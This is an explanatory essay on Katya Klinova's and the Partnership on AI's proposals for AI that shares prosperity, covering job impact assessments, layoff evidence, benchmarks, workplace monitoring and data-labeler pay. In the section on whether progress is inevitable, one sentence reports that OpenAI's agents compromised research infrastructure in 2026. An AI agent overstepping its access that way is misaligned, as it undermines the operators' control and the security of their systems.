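The op-ed recommended the Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023), to which both writers had contributed. The guidelines' main tool is a Job Impact Assessment that a company, government or union can use. The assessor goes through 10 signs that an AI system may help workers and 18 signs that it may harm them, and marks each one as present unless its likelihood is zero. The assessor then records who would gain and who would lose, by skill, location and demographic group, and how that might change over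 time, before repeating the exercise for suppliers, clients and competitors.

If a chatbot handles the simplest 30% of the work in a call center, the first warning sign is the amount of work lost, because the Partnership sets the threshold at 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by importance. A second is that the remaining calls will be harder on average, and a third applies if the developer trained the chatbot on recordings of the agents without their consent or without paying them. Faster service for customers would count as an opportunity.

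The assessor also estimates what share of the company's revenue will go to workers. If revenue stays at $10 million while wages and benefits fall from $4 million to $3 million, the share drops from 40% to 30%, which the Partnership considers a very strong sign of harm. The Partnership recommends leaving out top executives' pay, so that a bonus for the chief executive can't hide the fall. Leaving out that pay would also fix the same weakness in the trigger for the seed UBI.

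The assessment is better at finding problems than at comparing products. A 1% risk and a 90% risk both count as present, so almost any ambitious AI system will get a long list of warnings. The Partnership expects users to prioritize them afterward, first by severity and then by likelihood.

Governments could build the assessment into AI regulations and standards, or carry it out themselves. A region considering a tax break for a new warehouse could use it to ask how many of the promised jobs are likely to last. A finance ministry could use it to anticipate more unemployment claims and less revenue from wage taxes.

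### Why gains for some do not cancel losses for others

The Partnership rejects the idea of a "net benefit" to shared prosperity because the people who gain from an AI system are often not the ones it harms. Software that sets and monitors performance targets may make managers prouder of their work while their staff suffer more stress and injuries. Adding the two effects would hide the harm to the staff. The Partnership wants a plan to remove or reduce each risk, or to compensate the people affected. Where interests conflict, it gives more weight to the group with less power.

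A strict version of this rule would stop almost all labor-saving technology, since somebody nearly always loses. The Partnership avoids this by saying a warning sign does not automatically rule out a system. It also accepts that society has to decide how large a benefit to consumers justifies losing jobs. It cites US tire tariffs, which cost consumers around $900,000 per job saved, as too expensive. So the rule is best understood as a duty to help the people who lose out, even if society decides the technology is worth having.

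The rule also conflicts with the 2021 targets, because a company must subtract the jobs it destroys from those it creates to call itself "good jobs positive". The Guidelines set no numerical target for jobs. Under them, companies would commit publicly to identifying, disclosing and reducing severe risks, and each company would decide what counts as severe. The thresholds in the Guidelines are illustrative. For example, a developer might disclose the risks of any system that cost more than $1 million in computing and data work, and an employer might do so once AI had cut its costs or raised its revenue by more than 5%.

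This was a reasonable retreat from measurable commitments, since nobody had found a workable metric. Companies can start an assessment without knowing how many jobs would have existed otherwise. But a company can also follow the whole procedure, publish its risks and still eliminate thousands of jobs without missing any target.

### The evidence on jobs, up to late 2026

In 2021 Patnaik asked whether AI was already displacing workers. Klinova said that nobody could confidently attribute unemployment to technology, and that the harm appeared in wages, job quality and the labor share.

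The long-run figures in the tax paper support her on pay. In US private business outside farming, the labor share fell from 63% in 1980 to 56% in 2017. The median wage rose by only 16% after inflation while output per person doubled, and pay for men with only a high school diploma fell by 6%. Little of this can be due to AI, since employers advertised almost no AI jobs before the mid-2000s. Trade also contributed. Patnaik claimed that automation had caused more than 80% of manufacturing job losses, but Zwick found strong evidence for the effect of trade and offshoring and a weaker link with automation after 2000.

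By late 2026 some job losses had become visible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI, compared with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers. The layoffs go back to May 2023, so they average about 5,000 a month in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reported only 1,200 in October 2026. The losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

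Subtracting one figure from the other would repeat the mistake the Partnership warned against. A laid-off graphic designer can't easily take a job building a data center, and that work usually ends when the building is finished. The layoff count is also uncertain, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or keep quiet about AI when it is the real reason.

Klinova's claim that AI had not caused mass unemployment therefore still holds for the United States. Goldman's economists expect a "low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" to last through 2027, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). But this may change, since the bank also found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they do so again, low unemployment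 in a growing economy is weak evidence of how many jobs AI will eventually replace.

Layoff counts can't test the other half of Klinova's claim, because they don't measure pay or the labor share. Such counts, including Goldman's 208,000, also leave out people whom companies never hire, such as graduates when a company stops recruiting them. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cited an August 2026 Stanford study that estimated employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

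## The case put to AI developers and companies

Klinova asked the people who build AI to treat its effect on jobs as part of their work, instead of leaving it for governments to handle afterward. She made this case most directly on How AI Happens, a podcast for AI practitioners hosted by Rob Stevenson. Some of it had come up in December 2020 in HumAIn Podcast's *How to Ensure Worker Well-Being in Artificial Intelligence*, where she appeared with B Cavello, a technology specialist advising the US Senate. She also discussed AI and development in Age of AI's *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity with Katya Klinova*.

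### What "benefit all" promises

Klinova thought few companies had realized that a promise to benefit everyone literally means that nobody loses. Stevenson suggested that companies probably mean something looser, that their product would solve the same problem for everyone if everyone used it. But he noted that this considers people only as consumers and leaves out what happens to them as producers.

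Suppose a free translation app saves each user $50 a year. A translator who also saves $50 but loses $20,000 in annual income because of the app ends up $19,950 worse off. A company that counts only what its users save would record the translator as a beneficiary.

Klinova sometimes held companies to a looser standard than the literal one. In the same answer, she asked why anyone needs technology that hurts more people than it benefits, a much easier test that the translation app would pass. She also said it was important to remember the losers and help them adjust. This is the most workable of her standards, since a developer can't guarantee that nobody will lose but can try to find out who is likely to. It doesn't specify how much help is enough or who should pay for it.

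Klinova thought companies had made much more progress on their promises about fairness, transparency and safety than on their economic promises, which few had tried to put into practice. Fairness, transparency and safety had become established fields, with academic research and company funding.

### Benchmarks that measure AI against people

AI researchers often use human-parity benchmarks, which test whether a system matches people at a task such as recognizing images or transcribing speech. Klinova told Stevenson that these were potentially "very wrong goals". She wanted scarce talent to work on real shortages instead, such as those in health care. On the HumAIn podcast, she or Cavello said that with 8 billion people in the world, the last thing anyone needs is machines that compete with them at what they can already do.

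Seamans showed this habit when he spoke to the GovAI audience in June 2021. To show how fast AI was improving, he used a chart of errors on ImageNet, an image recognition test, and pointed out that AI had passed human performance by 2015 or 2016.

In 2023 Klinova wrote that AI leaderboards mark which models have beaten a "human baseline", but that the field lacked tests of how well a model helps workers without exploiting them. Suppose a radiologist reads 85% of scans correctly and an AI system reads 90%. The leaderboard would show the 90%, but not whether the two together reach 95%, or only 87% because the radiologist keeps overruling the AI's correct readings.

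But a high score does not determine how people will use a system. Software that gets half of a doctor's dictation wrong is a poor assistant too, so human parity can simply be a standard of quality. Klinova proposes measuring how well people and machines perform as a team, but that wouldn't protect jobs by itself either, because a more productive team may need fewer people.

Klinova argued that AI developers are driven by more than profit. In a draft of her chapter for an Oxford handbook, she used the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that four forces regulate any activity: law, markets, social norms and "architecture", here meaning the built-in features of the AI field. She quoted the AI scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the field's goal "has always been to create human-level or superhuman AI". She also cited research by David Broockman that found technology elites tend to favor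 redistribution but strongly oppose regulation of their industry. People with those views can automate work in good conscience and expect the government to compensate those who lose out. Klinova later added *Star Trek* as an influence, because it popularized the hope that technology would free people from having to sell their labor.

Talking to engineers on a podcast is a sensible way to change AI if norms and ambitions matter as much as Klinova thought, but taxes and laws will do more than persuasion if profit matters far more. She acknowledged that the cultural influences are harder to quantify. Seamans's survey of start-ups doesn't show which matters more, because it recorded only the companies' stated aims.

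### What OpenAI now wants to automate

Leading laboratories still treat human performance as a goal. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both goals are named after human jobs, and OpenAI grades tasks by how long a person would need to do them.

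OpenAI begins the announcement with the hope that artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can, will "benefit all of humanity". It then reports how much code its researchers write, how many experiments they run and how often its AI agents succeed, but does not estimate the effect on jobs.

Klinova's argument about abundant labor doesn't apply well to automating AI research. AI researchers are scarce, as she told Patnaik, and automating their work could speed up progress on the shortages she wanted technology to address. The risk to other workers is indirect, because faster AI research may lead sooner to systems that can do their jobs. OpenAI argues that automated research can lower the cost of advanced intelligence and so benefit people worldwide, but this again describes those people mainly as users.

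OpenAI's figures include something like the team measure that Klinova wanted. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, but people still set its priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents were answering the questions, and it moved on to other improvements. The team's members kept their jobs, but a call center that automates its most common questions may not have other work to offer.

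### Whether progress is inevitable

Klinova complained at Brookings that talk of unstoppable progress is self-serving. She or Cavello had made a similar point earlier on HumAIn, saying that AI moves forward only because "our hands are doing the work".

OpenAI has since shown that a company can pause work when it considers a risk serious enough. In summer 2026, after its agents compromised research infrastructure, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. But its experience also shows how hard it is to change a company's direction by restricting one project. When new security rules cut the computing power going to its most advanced class of models by 59% in a week, researchers shifted work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A company that abandoned one labor-replacing product could easily put the money into another, and a competitor could build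 the one it dropped. Klinova's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about the industry than about any single engineer.

At GovAI in January 2021, Klinova gave another reason for holding developers responsible. As AI spreads, she said, a distant technology company may affect workers as much as their own employer does, although they have no contract with it and no way to bargain. She described a contract that the union UNITE HERE had won from Marriott, which requires the hotel company to give 165 days' notice before introducing automation and to offer retraining. The contract didn't cover Airbnb, which took business from hotels without employing their staff. Airbnb is a difficult example, because many travelers preferred it, and Klinova accepted that such disruption can be a sign of a healthy economy. But it shows why agreements between workers and employers can't cover everything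 that AI developers do.

### When monitoring passes for help

The warehouse wristband that Klinova described in January 2021 was Amazon's, according to Solon (2018), *Amazon patents wristband that tracks warehouse workers' movements*. The patent doesn't show that Amazon used the device. Klinova did not name the company, which held a seat on PAI's board. Bell named Amazon that June, saying that injury rates were much higher in its warehouses with AI-enabled robots. She blamed the pace of work, which causes repetitive strain injuries, and compared many "augmentation" products to Taylorism, the early twentieth-century practice of timing and prescribing workers' movements.

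Companies can call such products augmenting because of how economists use the word. A technology augments labor if it raises the marginal product of labor, meaning the extra output from another hour of work. A tracker that pressures people into packing 110 boxes an hour instead of 100 meets that definition even if their pay stays the same and more of them get hurt. The Partnership on AI therefore recommends asking whether employers want more or fewer of these workers when the technology gets cheaper. If they want more, the technology complements the workers. This is a better test of demand for workers, though employers could also want more people for a miserable job.

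Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes call-center software that its makers market to customer service companies in India as coaching and "task augmentation". The same software also monitors agents' calls and chats for keywords.

Monitoring can also move business risk onto workers. Klinova recommended *Constant Boss*, a report by Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society, on how software schedules shifts by predicted demand. If a shop expects a slow afternoon and cancels an eight-hour shift at $15 an hour, the worker, who may have already paid for childcare, bears a $120 loss that the shop used to bear.

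In her handbook chapter, Klinova argued that a company's claim to augment humans means little without proof, because it is easy to make. She wanted companies to publish independent surveys of workers who use their systems, and to say whether those workers had a part in the decision to introduce AI and how they can challenge it. Surveys could reveal stress and injuries that productivity figures miss, provided workers can answer without their employer finding out.

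She was also concerned about how workers' data is used. Employers pay people for their time or for each task, she told Stevenson, but not for the recordings and clicks that may later train a system to replace them. She asked whether workers should own a share of the resulting product, and her chapter mentioned royalties and intellectual property rights.

Royalties might not help much. If recordings from 1,000 call-center agents train a chatbot that saves $10 million a year, a 5% royalty would pay each agent $500 a year, which would do little for someone who has lost a full-time job. A right to refuse would be worth more, especially if workers could use it to bargain collectively over how the company introduces the chatbot.

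### The people who label the data

Klinova told Brookings that she disliked the term "artificial intelligence" partly because so much human labor goes into it. She thought companies hid the people who label their data because admitting to "a little army of humans" would make the algorithms seem less artificial.

On the podcast How AI Happens, Klinova said that developers usually ask how to get a dataset labeled and don't think of themselves as hiring anyone. She wanted them to start with what a worker could earn in an hour. Suppose a developer pays 5 cents a label and each label takes 12 seconds. Someone who works the full hour without stopping can complete 300 labels and earn $15. Someone who spends 10 minutes of the hour on breaks and reading instructions can complete 250 labels and earn $12.50. If the developer then rejects 10% of those 250 labels and doesn't pay for them, the worker earns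 $11.25.

The instructions can cause the rejections. Klinova warned that a developer who keeps them short to save workers' time may get bad labels and blame the workers instead of the instructions. She also pointed out that some platforms don't pay workers for the time they spend reading instructions, which Stevenson had not known. PAI had published a guide to these decisions earlier that year, and its 2023 Guidelines recommend testing instructions, paying above the local living wage and giving workers a way to report problems.

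Sama, the podcast's sponsor, sells data labeling to AI developers. Klinova said that labelers don't automatically get good conditions unless a developer uses "a really good provider", and then praised Sama as one of the first partners in PAI's work on data sourcing. Stevenson told listeners that he hadn't asked her to say so. The episode ended with an advertisement for Sama's services. The sponsorship doesn't make Klinova's questions less useful, but praise from a partner on a sponsored podcast is poor evidence of how Sama treats its workers.

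More recent evidence suggests that the problems she described are common in the United States too. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

Unpaid time was a large part of the problem. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for it. For someone with the median pay and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce the effective wage to about $11.76 an hour.

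The survey is small, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer a union's questions. Some of the answers should still worry AI developers, because rushed and confused workers produce worse data. Among respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those whose tasks came with a time estimate, more than half thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. Just over a third of respondents also believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, as Klinova had feared, though that doesn't show how many will lose their jobs.

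### How the industry responded

Klinova described AI companies as indifferent more than opposed. In their UN brief, Klinova and Bell wrote that the science and technology communities' response to economists' warnings had been "lacking", apart from some spending on digital retraining. They thought some technologists dismissed other people's knowledge as non-expert. They also warned that a technology's makers can treat its harms to outsiders as "someone else's problem". The Guidelines say that very few AI developers publicly acknowledge how much disruption their systems might cause. Klinova and Bell had an interest in the matter because the ideas being ignored were partly their own.

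No AI company offered a rebuttal in the podcast interview, the GovAI webinars or the Brookings discussion, and Klinova and Bell did not name any company that had rejected their proposals. Companies may have objected in private, and they had little reason to argue in public against voluntary guidelines they could ignore.

Some AI companies did engage with the subject. Klinova and Bell noted that OpenAI had cited PAI's 2021 agenda in a research plan on the economic effects of AI that writes code. Google executives also used the phrase "shared prosperity" in a paper, *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), where they stress AI's potential to raise productivity and ask whether it will bring about broad economic growth. Ben-Ishai and Klinova also sat on the same panel about technology and the workforce, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's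 *Event Recap*. None of this amounts to adopting job targets or the Guidelines, and PAI was still asking readers to help "drive adoption" of the Guidelines.

The clearest public criticism concerned PAI's influence on companies in general. It came from the digital rights group Access Now, which resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. Access Now wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", and that civil society had an increasingly small role. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but PAI took no position on such a ban. Amazon and Microsoft, both PAI members, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition.

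PAI's director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that PAI had been running programs for only two years and that changing an industry takes time. She said members had already made some "incremental choices" because of PAI, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a contest to detect deepfakes. She declined to name the companies involved in PAI's work on fairness and transparency.

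Klinova's program had only just begun when the resignation came, so the resignation was not a judgment on it. But Lyons's example suggests why the program would be harder than helping to detect deepfakes, which costs a company little. Taking responsibility for jobs could mean changing or giving up a profitable product.

In *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, Klinova and Bell also proposed a law that would make AI companies measure and disclose their effect on jobs. The law would apply to companies that ignore voluntary guidelines, but it would still need the metric that PAI had not managed to produce.
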